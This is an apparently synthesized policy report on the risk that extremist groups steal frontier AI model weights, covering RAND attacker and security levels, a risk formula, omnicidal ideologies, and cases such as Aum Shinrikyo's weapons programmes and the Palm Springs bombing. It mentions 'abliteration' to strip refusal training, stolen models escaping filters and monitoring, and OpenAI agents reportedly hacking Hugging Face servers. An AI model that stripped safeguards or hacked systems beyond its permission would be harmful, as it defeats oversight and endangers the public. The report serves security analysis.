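# Security threats to frontier AI model weights from non-state extremist groups

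## Model weights, attackers and the steps from theft to harm

Model weights are the numbers that determine what an AI model can do. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long series of multiplications and additions. The program converts text to numbers, combines them with the weights, and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The developer then runs huge quantities of text through the program and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. When training ends, the developer saves the weights to a file, and a copy of that file works exactly as well as the original.

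Frontier models are those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Governments and commercial rivals are the most obvious groups that might want to steal their weights. A less obvious one is a non-state group that wants to kill people on an enormous scale, perhaps everyone, and believes that a capable model would help. Such a group would have to take the weights from the developer's systems without permission, which security specialists call exfiltration, or get them from someone who had. It would then have to run the model and act on its answers in the physical world.

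### Closed models, open-weight models and safeguards

A developer can keep a model's weights private or publish them. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through the developer's own interface, either a chatbot or a channel through which other software sends requests. Each request goes to machines the developer controls, where the model runs, and only the answer comes back. Engineers use the term "inference" for running a trained model, as opposed to training it.

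The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download them, alter them and run the model on their own hardware. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it.

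The developer of a closed model uses several safeguards against misuse. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and this tendency to refuse is stored in the weights. Separate programs filter the model's inputs and outputs, and staff and software monitor accounts for signs of misuse. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed that people had used the model in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts. According to CBS News, Anthropic was able to discover this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees.

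A thief who copies the weights leaves most of these safeguards behind. The filters and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, and the model works without them. The effects of refusal training are stored in the weights, but the thief can alter those. CTC Sentinel describes a process nicknamed abliteration, which removes a model's capacity to refuse. At frontier scale the outcome is uncertain, and stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals. The common claim that a stolen model has no safeguards is therefore right about filters and monitoring but slightly too strong about refusal, which takes some work to remove.

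A theft is also hard to undo. The developer of a closed model can ban a user, repair a filter or withdraw the model, but it cannot do any of this to a stolen copy on someone else's machine.

### The case for guarding weights first

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, argues that developers should put protecting the weights ahead of protecting their other secrets, mainly because the weights condense everything that went into training. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, the report cites estimates of thousands of GPU-years of computing (a GPU-year is one specialised chip running for a year), a reported training cost of $78 million, and training data rumoured to exceed ten terabytes. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million to train. Anyone rebuilding such a model from scratch would need the computing and the data,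 as well as the research and the many small refinements that made the training work.

According to RAND, someone who already has a model's weights needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (how the weights fit together) to run it. RAND put the cost of computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. That price is for machines that are already running, and it doesn't show whether a clandestine group could get suitable ones. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights because an engineer could memorize it, and thinks a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

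Model weights are the most valuable target for thieves and also one of the easier ones to defend. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so unauthorised copying is easier to notice or prevent than the leak of a short document. Most people who use the weights in their work don't need to read the whole file, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying. Training data, by contrast, often come from public sources and are partly outside the developer's control.

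A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), is about stolen research know-how, but its comparison of know-how with weights supports the focus on weights in the case of extremist groups. A stolen weight file gives its holder a capability that works at once. A training technique is useful only to a thief who has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, or who has a buyer with those resources. Few extremist groups could plausibly train a frontier model, so the weights are worth far more to them than the know-how. However, some techniques for improving a model after training take few resources, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use them to strengthen models that anyone can download.

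RAND's 2024 study left out misuse through a developer's legitimate interface. It observed that once a developer has published a model, guarding particular copies has no further value. Leaks have the same effect, and by early 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

### From intention to harm

For a stolen model to end in mass killing, several things have to happen in order. A group must exist that wants mass death. It must try to get a frontier model's weights, succeed, get the model running, and turn the model's help into actual harm. The expected number of such events in a year is then a product:

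**Expected events per year = number of groups × chance of trying × chance of getting the weights × chance of running them × chance of causing the harm**

The probability of each step is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The chance of getting the weights, for example, applies to a group that wants mass death *and* has decided to try to get them, and it may differ a lot from the chance for a typical violent group. Groups that attempt something so technical are probably richer and more skilled than most, and a group able to break into an AI laboratory is probably better than average at running a stolen model. Multiplying figures for the average group would therefore make the overall estimate too low.

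Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten such groups, each with a 5% chance of trying in a given year, a 2% chance of getting the weights if it tries, a 25% chance of then running them, and a 1% chance of causing the intended harm after that. Multiplying these gives one event in 40,000 years. If all four chances were too low by a factor of three, a modest error for quantities like these, the result would be roughly one event in 500 years. The same multiplication also helps defenders, because cutting any single factor to a tenth cuts the whole risk to a tenth, whatever the other factors are.

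Three complications matter when putting evidence into the formula.

- **Repeated attempts add up.** RAND makes this point about its own estimates of how feasible each kind of attack is, which describe a single operation. An attack with a 5% chance of success has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.
- **The thief and the user need not be the same people.** A criminal gang or an angry employee might steal a model for other reasons and post it online. A group would then need no more than a download, and every such group would have the model at once. The expected number of events still adds up correctly, but the danger would arrive in a lump after one leak instead of being spread over many separate thefts.
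- **The product counts harm done with a stolen model, which is more than the harm that theft adds.** A group that could have done the same thing with an open-weight model gained nothing from stealing. The quantity that matters for policy is the marginal risk, the harm beyond what the same group could manage with models it can already get. To find it, one replaces the last factor with a difference: the chance of causing the harm with the stolen model, minus the chance with the best available substitute.

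None of the five factors is well measured. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the methods for measuring the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI "nascent", a limitation that directly affects the last factor. The most detailed public figures on the chance of getting the weights are RAND's feasibility scores, which are pooled expert judgements, not counts of real thefts. The formula is useful mainly for separating questions that people tend to confuse. For example, evidence that a model would be dangerous in the wrong hands helps in estimating the harm after a theft, but doesn't show whether anyone could steal the model.

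### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

The chance of stealing the weights depends on how strong the attacker is and how good the defences are. RAND built matching scales for attacks and defences. It grades attacks from OC1 to OC5 (operational capacity) by the people, time and money behind them, and defences from SL1 to SL5 (security level) by which of those attacks they should stop.

| Attack | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Matching defence |
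|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2: likely to stop most opportunistic efforts by professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access to the organisation | SL3: likely to stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
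| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4: likely to stop most standard operations by leading state-level attackers |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: might plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states |

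The figures are rough upper limits for one operation, not for the organisation behind it, so a skilled hacking group that makes a half-hearted attempt counts as OC2 that time. From OC2 to OC3, the budget grows a hundredfold and the team grows from one person to ten. From OC3 to OC4, the budget grows only tenfold. The bigger change is that the attacker now has a state's help, including the ability to intercept communications, and an extremist group could not get all of that with money alone.

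RAND lists "well-resourced terrorist organizations" among its examples of OC3, alongside famous criminal hacking groups, disgruntled employees and industrial spies. SL3 is therefore the level most relevant to theft by an extremist group. A developer that really met it should be able to stop most such groups, and would need the far more expensive protections of SL4 and SL5 mainly against states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that the two companies are at or just below SL3.

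RAND includes only well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, a category it defines by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind an operation. A terrorist organisation belongs there if it can field the equivalent of ten experienced professionals for months, with $1 million and serious infrastructure, and plenty of violent groups could not. RAND drew on interviews with 32 people: government and industry security specialists, staff of AI companies, independent AI experts and two experts on insider threats. The listed specialisms do not include terrorism research, so the placement is best read as a security expert's guess about what a capable terrorist group might look like.

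An insider is the other, much cheaper route to OC3, because a single believer already employed at a laboratory could qualify with almost no money. RAND put insiders and outside hacking teams in the same category because defending against them takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. RAND does not include insider attacks among those SL2 should withstand, and calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Many of the measures SL3 adds, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights, are meant to counter insiders.

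Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker definitions unchanged in 2026, but AI may be changing who meets them. CBS News mentions that OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. RAND defined each category by comparison ("comparable to ten individuals" for OC3), so the definitions still apply if software does part of the work. A group with two competent people and good tools might carry out an operation that would have required ten in 2024.

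## Groups that want mass death or human extinction

The formula for the expected number of catastrophes starts with the number of groups that want one. Nobody has a reliable count, partly because people who talk about ending the world want different things. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2023) separates four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off worldwide violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. A group can have more than one. Torres treats aim and motive as largely independent, so we can't tell how many people a group wants dead just from knowing that it is religious or ecological.

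*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) defines existential terrorists as those who aim to cause human extinction, a global collapse of civilisation, or something close to either. Many definitions of terrorism require an attempt to intimidate people or send them a message, but Kallenborn and Ackerman drop that requirement because extinction would leave nobody to receive the message. Their definition excludes a great deal of severe violence, normally including even a terrorist nuclear attack on New York.

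Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful want to end humanity, whether from despair, delusion or private beliefs. In a group planning human extinction, nearly all the members would have to want it, and the usual reasons for drifting into a violent group, such as family loyalty, romance or thrill-seeking, are unlikely to make anyone want that. The remaining motive is ideology, for which they find three candidates: the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can follow, extreme environmentalism, and a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about minimising suffering.

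An older typology, in *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016), lists five kinds of agent that might destroy the world if they had the means: superintelligent AI, rogue states, religious terrorists, ecoterrorists, and "idiosyncratic" actors with private grudges. Torres suspects that the idiosyncratic kind has the most potential members. The list had no separate category for negative utilitarians, but Torres added one a few months later in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016).

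### Religious groups that hope to hasten the end

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the standard example. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that Aum had to start the apocalypse itself and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. In a shorter version of their paper for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Kallenborn and Ackerman describe the intended catastrophe as a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Torres writes in *Agential Risks* that people with "great karma" and people under Aum's protection were supposed to survive. Aum therefore accepted death on an enormous scale but did not want human extinction.

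The Islamic State is harder to classify, and Torres described it in two different ways in the same year. *Agential Risks* lists it among movements that have advocated something like omnicide, the killing of everyone. Its followers expected a final battle near the Syrian town of Dabiq, then the return of Jesus and God's judgement on those who reject Islam. *Who would destroy the world?* instead uses it as an example of an organisation that would defeat its own aims by using weapons of total destruction, because it wanted Muslim control of the Middle East. The second reading seems better, because the group fought to hold and govern territory, and in its prophecy God carries out the final punishment of unbelievers.

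Most people who expect the end of the world do nothing to bring it about. Torres cites a 2010 Pew poll in which 41% of Americans said Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Torres also expects apocalyptic movements to multiply as climate change and species loss put societies under stress. That may be right, but the belief is so common and the violence so rare that the belief alone is nearly useless for predicting who will attack. Kallenborn and Ackerman therefore limit their concern to activist believers, who think they must do the destroying themselves, and exclude passive believers, who prepare and wait.

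Some apocalyptic groups have directed their violence at their own members. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American group with beliefs about UFOs, killed themselves because they thought the Earth was about to be "recycled" and wanted to leave it on a spacecraft. In Uganda, the leaders of the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God faced a failed prophecy and unrest among their followers, and 778 people died in the slaughter that followed. Kallenborn and Ackerman count Heaven's Gate among their examples of world-destroying belief, so their category is much wider than the set of groups that threaten outsiders.

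One kind of religious belief could support human extinction outright. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention believers who accept that all physical life will end and trust that something immortal will remain. Dying with everyone else would not deter such people.

### Ecological extremists who see humanity as the harm

The most explicit calls for extinction come from the fringes of environmentalism. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto describes humans as an alien species that must be removed from the planet. In 1989, a contributor to the *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would kill only humans. The Finnish writer Pentti Linkola spoke of mass death rather than extinction, saying he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button meant that millions of people would die. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote all three as evidence of what people have wished for, but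 report no attacks in any of these cases.

RISE, a small group in Chicago in the 1970s, sought to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a cadre of environmentally enlightened revolutionaries, according to Kallenborn and Ackerman. They point out that this plan limited the group's choice of weapon, because the revolutionaries would need a habitable planet.

Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, carried out a bombing campaign for nearly 20 years in the name of destroying industrial society. Torres stresses that he wanted to end technological civilisation, and that deaths would have been a by-product. The distinction helps us understand him and guess which weapons would appeal to someone like him. Even so, billions of people depend on industrial farming and medicine and would probably not survive the sudden collapse of industrial society.

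Some people also want humanity to go extinct without wanting to kill anyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement thinks the planet would be better off without people, but rejects violence and coercion as means to that end. James Lee, who entered the Discovery Channel's building near Washington in 2010 with a gun and explosives, demanded television programmes on how to reverse civilisation and wanted people to stop having children. Police shot him dead after he aimed his gun at a hostage. Torres thinks Lee would "probably" have pressed a button that sterilised every human being. That is a reasonable guess about a man who was prepared to use violence. Many claims about who would destroy the world rest on similar guesses about what people would do in hypothetical situations.

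### People who think that ending life ends suffering

Negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters morally, seems to imply that painlessly killing everyone would be a success. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this objection in 1958 with his figure of a "benevolent world-exploder". As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no non-state actor that had explicitly adopted the doctrine as its platform. In 2025, a bomber in California acted on beliefs close to it.

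On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and destroying the clinic's building. Four people were injured, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The main official account, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, draws on an affidavit from the investigation. It attributes the attack to "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", which it explains as the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. This is the investigators' description, and the announcement doesn't quote Bartkus. The day after the bombing Akil Davis, who runs the FBI's Los Angeles office, called Bartkus's ideology nihilistic, according to the Greek news site ekriti.gr's *Επίθεση σε κλινική στην Καλιφόρνια*.

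Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state, with providing material support to terrorists. They said he shared Bartkus's views, sent him about 180 pounds of an explosive precursor and paid for another 90 pounds. Park had also stayed at Bartkus's home for two weeks that winter, and according to the affidavit, the two men ran experiments in Bartkus's room and garage. Park died in federal custody in June 2025, the month of his arrest (Straight Arrow News, *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*), so the allegations against him were never tested in court.

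According to the affidavit, records from an AI chat application show that, three days before Park arrived, Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions with the chemical and fuel. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) adds that he asked how fast explosives detonate. The Justice Department did not name the application in its announcement, describe its answers or say whether they helped him. The case is good evidence that a person with these beliefs will turn to a chatbot while preparing an attack, but it is no evidence that the chatbot made the attack possible. Bartkus used an ordinary chat service, which did not require stolen weights.

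The bombing was also far from an attempt at extinction. Bartkus chose a single building that symbolized the creation of new life, and he killed only himself. Park's alleged part in it is more worrying. If prosecutors were right, two people who lived in different states and both thought non-existence was best cooperated on a bomb. That would be a minimal example of the shared ideology that Kallenborn and Ackerman expected to be very rare.

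### Nihilists, accelerationists and private grudges

Most terrorists present their violence as a means to a better society. Torres Soriano's *On the Margins of Terrorist Propaganda* describes a minority of nihilistic extremists who have no utopia or programme for change, reject any hope of building a different future, and treat destruction as an end in itself. They therefore lack one of the main restraints on other violent groups, which is having a goal that human extinction would defeat. The Irish Republican Army, one of the paper's examples, could not have recovered Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. But nihilistic extremists don't necessarily plan to kill everyone. The paper describes them as wanting to destroy the existing order, an aim closer to collapse than to extinction.

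Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, describes far-right accelerationism as an attempt to hasten the end of the current system, and says that white supremacist accelerationists have attacked both perceived enemies and critical infrastructure. They want a collapse that would probably kill a great many people. But white supremacists presumably want white people to survive, so they would not want human extinction.

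Torres's idiosyncratic actors are the hardest to generalise about. One example is Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who in 2004 drove an armoured bulldozer through several buildings in his town and killed nobody but himself. Another is the pair who murdered 12 students and a teacher at Columbine High School in 1999. They had also planted bombs that failed to go off, which Torres notes could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres thinks the pair would have pressed a button that ended the world. That may be right, but they chose to attack their own school, and hating people they had never met would have been a further step.

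### Who is supposed to survive

Torres's *Agential Risks* proposes a strict test for an agent who would deliberately cause extinction. The agent must be both suicidal, meaning it does not value its own survival, and omnicidal, meaning it wants everyone else dead. In 2016 Torres knew of no notable group that met both conditions. The cases above show much the same pattern.

| Group or person | Aim | Who would be left | What happened |
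|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Apocalyptic war | Its own members and people with "great karma" | Nerve gas attack in Tokyo; 13 dead |
| Islamic State | Final battle and rule by believers | Believers | War and terrorism |
| RISE | Death of nearly everyone | A small cadre of revolutionaries | An attempt at mass killing in the 1970s |
| Ted Kaczynski | End of industrial civilisation | Humanity, without modern technology | Bombing campaign of nearly 20 years |
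| Heaven's Gate | Escape from a doomed Earth | Its members, but no longer in their bodies | 39 suicides |
| Gaia Liberation Front | Extinction | Nobody | A manifesto |
| Guy Bartkus | Attack on a fertility clinic, from a belief that non-existence is best | He gave up his own life | Car bomb; four injured |

The three groups with the most ambitious plans against outsiders, Aum, the Islamic State and RISE, all wanted a future that included their own people. Heaven's Gate and Bartkus gave up their own lives but did not try to kill everyone else. Scholars pick these cases because they are striking, so the table cannot be used to estimate what percentage of groups are omnicidal. Still, it would be surprising if committed omnicidal groups were common and the literature had missed them.

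A group's hope of surviving does little to protect anyone else. A plan that spares a few hundred followers would kill nearly as many people as one that spares nobody, and the planners may be wrong about what they can control. Torres gives the example of a doomsday cult that accidentally releases a pathogen while preparing for the day it plans to act. The hope of surviving affects which weapons a group wants. RISE needed the planet to remain habitable, whereas Torres expects a negative utilitarian to prefer a weapon that would probably kill everyone over one that would leave many survivors in pain.

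### Violence by people who fear extinction by AI

In two recent cases, people reportedly turned to violence because they thought AI would destroy humanity. These cases belong in a separate category because the reported motive was to prevent extinction.

The Zizians are a cult-like group that Abrams says "was linked to six deaths". Their leader, Ziz LaSota, came out of the Rationalists, an online community interested in technology and philosophy where concern about AI is common. Abrams doesn't consider LaSota representative of that community. According to Abrams, LaSota gradually came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. This account comes from an opinion article about rhetoric. "Linked to" is a much weaker claim than a conviction, and Abrams doesn't connect any particular death to a belief about AI, so the article doesn't establish that all six deaths were anti-AI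 killings.

In *Criminal Complaint* (2026), FBI agent Villalobos alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to San Francisco and, at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, threw a lit incendiary device at one of two neighbouring houses owned by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, setting fire to the top of the driveway gate. Villalobos also alleges that Moreno-Gama struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair at about 5 a.m. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Neither incident injured anyone, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

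The evidence of motive is a document that police took from the suspect when they arrested him. Villalobos reports that the suspect wrote in it that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, listed the names and addresses of other people who run or fund AI companies, and gave one part a title about "our impending extinction". Abrams adds that the suspect had said on a podcast before the attack that AI would probably end the human race.

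Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to damage property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. State prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder. At his first court appearance, a judge postponed his arraignment to 5 May, according to International Business Times UK's *The AI 'Last Warning' Manifesto*. After the hearing, his public defender called the case "a property crime at best" and said Moreno-Gama had been in an acute mental health crisis, as Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported. These accounts all predate any trial. The allegations about his actions rest on surveillance video and an arrest at the scene, but his intentions and state of mind are in dispute.

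Someone who believes that frontier AI will kill everyone is unlikely to steal model weights, because they have little reason to make another copy of such a system and run it without safeguards. The danger to a laboratory is to its staff and buildings, and counting such people among the groups that want mass death would inflate the first factor of the formula. But someone who decided that only the collapse of industrial civilisation could stop AI would want a catastrophe, and Abrams calls Kaczynski an inspiration to many anti-technology extremists. Neither the reporting on the Zizians nor the complaint against Moreno-Gama describes a plan of that kind.

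### Whether such groups are too rare to matter

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm, at least in the near to medium term, though they think it theoretically possible. Their reasons concern ability more than motive, since several violent groups have wanted to do something of the sort but fell far short of being able to. The conclusion is a considered judgement with no numerical estimate, and they call their comparison of the possible routes to existential harm preliminary. It also covers only extinction and the collapse of civilisation, so an attack that killed a hundred thousand people could be a good deal more likely without contradicting it.

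Half a century of cases from several continents includes only a handful of groups that wanted mass death or human extinction, and most of those wanted something less than extinction. This gives a lot of support to the argument that people with these aims are so few that the subject can be ignored.

The reply is that the rarity of people who want to kill everybody protected us mainly because destruction was difficult. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one person in ten million would seriously try to do it, or 800 people worldwide. If only 10,000 people have the skills, the expected number with both the wish and the skills is 0.001. If better tools raise the number of capable people to ten million, the expected number is one, even though the wish is no more common. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this fall in required skill "deskilling". They consider it central to the threat from biotechnology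 and name AI among the developments that could lower the barriers considerably. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres makes a similar calculation about accidents. If 500 people each had a doomsday button and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years is about 99%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the button exists and that wanting to kill everyone is unrelated to having the skills to do it. Years of scientific training might filter out people who want everyone dead, but Torres cites a finding that well-educated, technologically literate men are the largest demographic in the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement. People who want human extinction also don't necessarily try to kill anyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, is peaceful.

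AI's biggest effect might be to reduce the need for accomplices. Kallenborn and Ackerman are fairly reassuring about motive because they think existential harm would take several people, and several people who all want it are hard to bring together. A model that could do the work of a few expert colleagues would let one person who wanted such harm act without recruiting others, and Kallenborn and Ackerman are almost certain that such individuals exist.

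This argument is much stronger for models that anyone can use than for models that must be stolen. Deskilling helps a person who already has a capable model, but stealing a closed one itself takes skill. For its category of well-resourced terrorist organisations, RAND assumes the equivalent of ten experienced professionals working for months. The isolated person who would gain most from a stolen model usually can't steal it, and is more likely to use a chat program, as Bartkus did. The exceptions are a believer who already works at a laboratory and a leak caused by someone else.

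## The money, skills and time extremist groups can muster

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had far more money and time than the $1 million and few months that RAND assumes for an OC3 operation, and it recruited scientists. Its history is the best available evidence of what an apocalyptic group can do with such resources. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed its weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They relied heavily on interviews and letters in which former insiders, some on death row, described their own work. The head of the biological programme declined to talk, so the account of his work comes from colleagues, who disagreed about parts of it.

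### What Aum had to work with

Aum had 1,300 followers in July 1987 and about 4,000 by the end of 1989. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its Japanese membership at about 10,000 by 1995, and says it controlled about two dozen properties in Japan and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. The most useful followers were the monks and nuns, who cut ties with their families and gave the cult everything they owned. Their number rose from three at the end of 1986 to 390 at the end of 1989.

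*The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo*, published by the Israeli counter-terrorism institute ICT, reports estimates of Aum's assets ranging from $300 million to $1 billion. The money came from new members' savings, tax-exempt businesses staffed by followers, fraud and extortion. Even the low estimate is 300 times RAND's budget for an OC3 operation. The United Nations later estimated that the cult's planned nerve gas factory had cost $30 million, including the building and its contents, which is three times the budget for OC4. But a failed campaign in Japan's 1990 parliamentary election cost about $7 million and briefly threatened the cult's finances, and one of its leaders ran off with another $1.5 million.

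Several of the leaders had good scientific educations. Murai Hideo had studied physics and worked in research and development at Kobe Steel. Endo Seiichi had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University, Tsuchiya Masami had a master's degree in chemistry, and Nakagawa Tomomasa was a doctor. Joyu Fumihiro, who had a master's in telecommunications, resigned from Japan's space agency after a month to become a monk. All five joined in their twenties, so they had little experience of running large projects.

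Aum also had about five years, from the spring of 1990 to March 1995, in which the police mostly left it alone. In November 1989, members murdered Sakamoto Tsutsumi, a lawyer representing followers' families, along with his wife and baby son. An Aum badge turned up at the scene, but the police took 16 days to visit the cult, and by then Asahara and several of the killers had gone to Germany. Japan had no law against making poison gas. Danzig and colleagues attribute much of the police's passivity to conditions in 1990s Japan, where religious organisations had wide freedom and few people worried about terrorism. They think a factory of that size would be harder to hide today.

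### A biological programme that failed and a chemical one that partly worked

Aum tried biological weapons first. In 1990 it set out to mass-produce botulinum toxin, a nerve poison made by a bacterium, and Danzig and colleagues estimate that it brewed as much as 450 tonnes of liquid. Members sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice. Even a follower who slipped into a fermentation tank and nearly drowned showed no sign of poisoning.

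The second attempt, in 1992 and 1993, used a harmless anthrax strain that vets use as a vaccine. Insiders told Danzig's team that everyone involved knew the strain was originally harmless but believed Endo had made it lethal by genetic engineering. Later laboratory analysis of a surviving sample indicated that he had not. The cult moved to mass production without confirming that the product worked, and again hurt nobody.

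The chemical programme went better. Tsuchiya learned how to make sarin, a nerve agent, mainly by reading the scientific literature, and he produced a first small quantity in the summer of 1993, within about a month of setting up a small laboratory. Murai then asked for about 70 tonnes. Aum built the $30 million factory to make it and eventually assigned about 100 followers to the work. Danzig's team concluded that the factory had made no sarin and that every attack had used sarin from the laboratory, though before further interviews they had thought the factory made a little.

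In June 1994, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin from a truck in the city of Matsumoto to attack judges who were about to rule on a case involving the cult. The judges survived, but the gas drifted into nearby homes, killing eight people and injuring 200. The cult's subway attack the following March killed 13 and sent about 6,000 people to hospital, though Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred had serious physical injuries. *Chronology of Aum Shinrikyo's CBW Activities* (Ballard, Pate and colleagues, 2005) gives a lower count of 12 dead, 17 critically injured, 37 severely injured and 984 slightly injured. The cult had hundreds of millions of dollars and spent half a decade on its weapons, but it killed only about 20 people with chemical weapons and nobody with biological ones. Kallenborn and Ackerman, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, think an engineered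 pathogen able to wipe out humanity would probably take resources that no terrorist group has ever had.

### Why money and graduates did not suffice

Part of the explanation is that the programmes needed different kinds of skill. At the launch of the study's first edition, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). A chemist can also check the strength of a chemical agent within an hour, but testing a biological one usually takes long animal trials. Endo could therefore keep blaming the sprayers for killing his anthrax while others suspected the anthrax itself, and the cult never settled the matter.

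Aum's larger problem was that it could trust very few people with the work. According to Bleek, roughly a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the murders and the attacks. Danzig and colleagues add that the same leaders did most of the research and supervised production. Because Aum could not advertise for a bacteriologist as a company would, it chose the nearest match among its trusted believers, a virologist, to run a programme based on bacteria. Joyu tried to recruit a Russian chemical engineer with experience of making sarin, but failed. Although the cult had 10,000 members, its team for secret work was not much larger than the ten people RAND assumes for OC3, and those members were also busy with lawsuits, religious duties and killing critics.

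The cult's hierarchy made its technical problems worse. Before an attack in December 1993, a member named Takizawa warned Murai that the truck he was converting to spread sarin would catch fire. Murai, who outranked him, ignored the warning. The truck caught fire during the attack and the driver was badly poisoned. Tsuchiya, the cult's best chemist, said he had to use a method he thought inferior because its supporters outranked him, and that Murai scolded him when he protested. Endo held high rank partly because of his religious achievements and fundraising, so his programme continued despite repeated failures.

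The leaders also insisted on making things themselves, to save money or keep secrets. Because a European sprayer would have taken two months to get, Asahara ordered his followers to build one, and it broke repeatedly. Members also got distracted by other ideas, looking for uranium in Australia, talking about plasma weapons and going to Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's papers on machines meant to cause earthquakes.

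Bleek thinks that if Aum had solved one problem in its biological programme, such as finding a dangerous strain, several others would still have stopped it. Danzig and colleagues put more weight on the cult's persistence. Aum went back to its programmes after every setback, improved its equipment and eventually killed people, and Nakagawa believed it would have been mass-producing sarin within a few more years. Both readings fit the evidence, because Bleek's is mostly about biology and that of Danzig and colleagues is mostly about chemistry.

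Hacking, like chemistry, gives quick feedback, since an intruder learns at once whether a password works. People can also teach themselves a great deal from public material. Both should make it easier for amateurs to improve. But an intruder, unlike Aum's chemist Tsuchiya, faces defenders who look for break-ins and repair the weakness afterwards, so a failed attempt can make the next one harder. Aum's trial and error would probably work less well against an AI laboratory that noticed the first attempt.

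### What Aum took from laboratories and companies

Aum once tried to steal the starting material for a weapon. Nakagawa told Danzig's team that Endo attempted to take an anthrax strain from a research institute and failed. Endo then turned to a sympathiser outside the cult who could get him one. Danzig and colleagues think this was probably a friend from his time at a veterinary university that had a substantial anthrax collection. Genetic analysis supports this, as the cult's sample closely matched a vaccine strain the university had at the time. Danzig's team calls the match suggestive, not conclusive, because many places use that vaccine.

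Aum Shinrikyo's attempt to steal bacteria is a small but relevant precedent. The group had ample money and could have ordered bacteria from a commercial collection, but it feared that investigators would trace the order. Its burglary failed, but a contact with legitimate access supplied what it wanted, or something close to it. At an AI laboratory, the equivalent contact would be an employee or contractor who believes in the group's cause.

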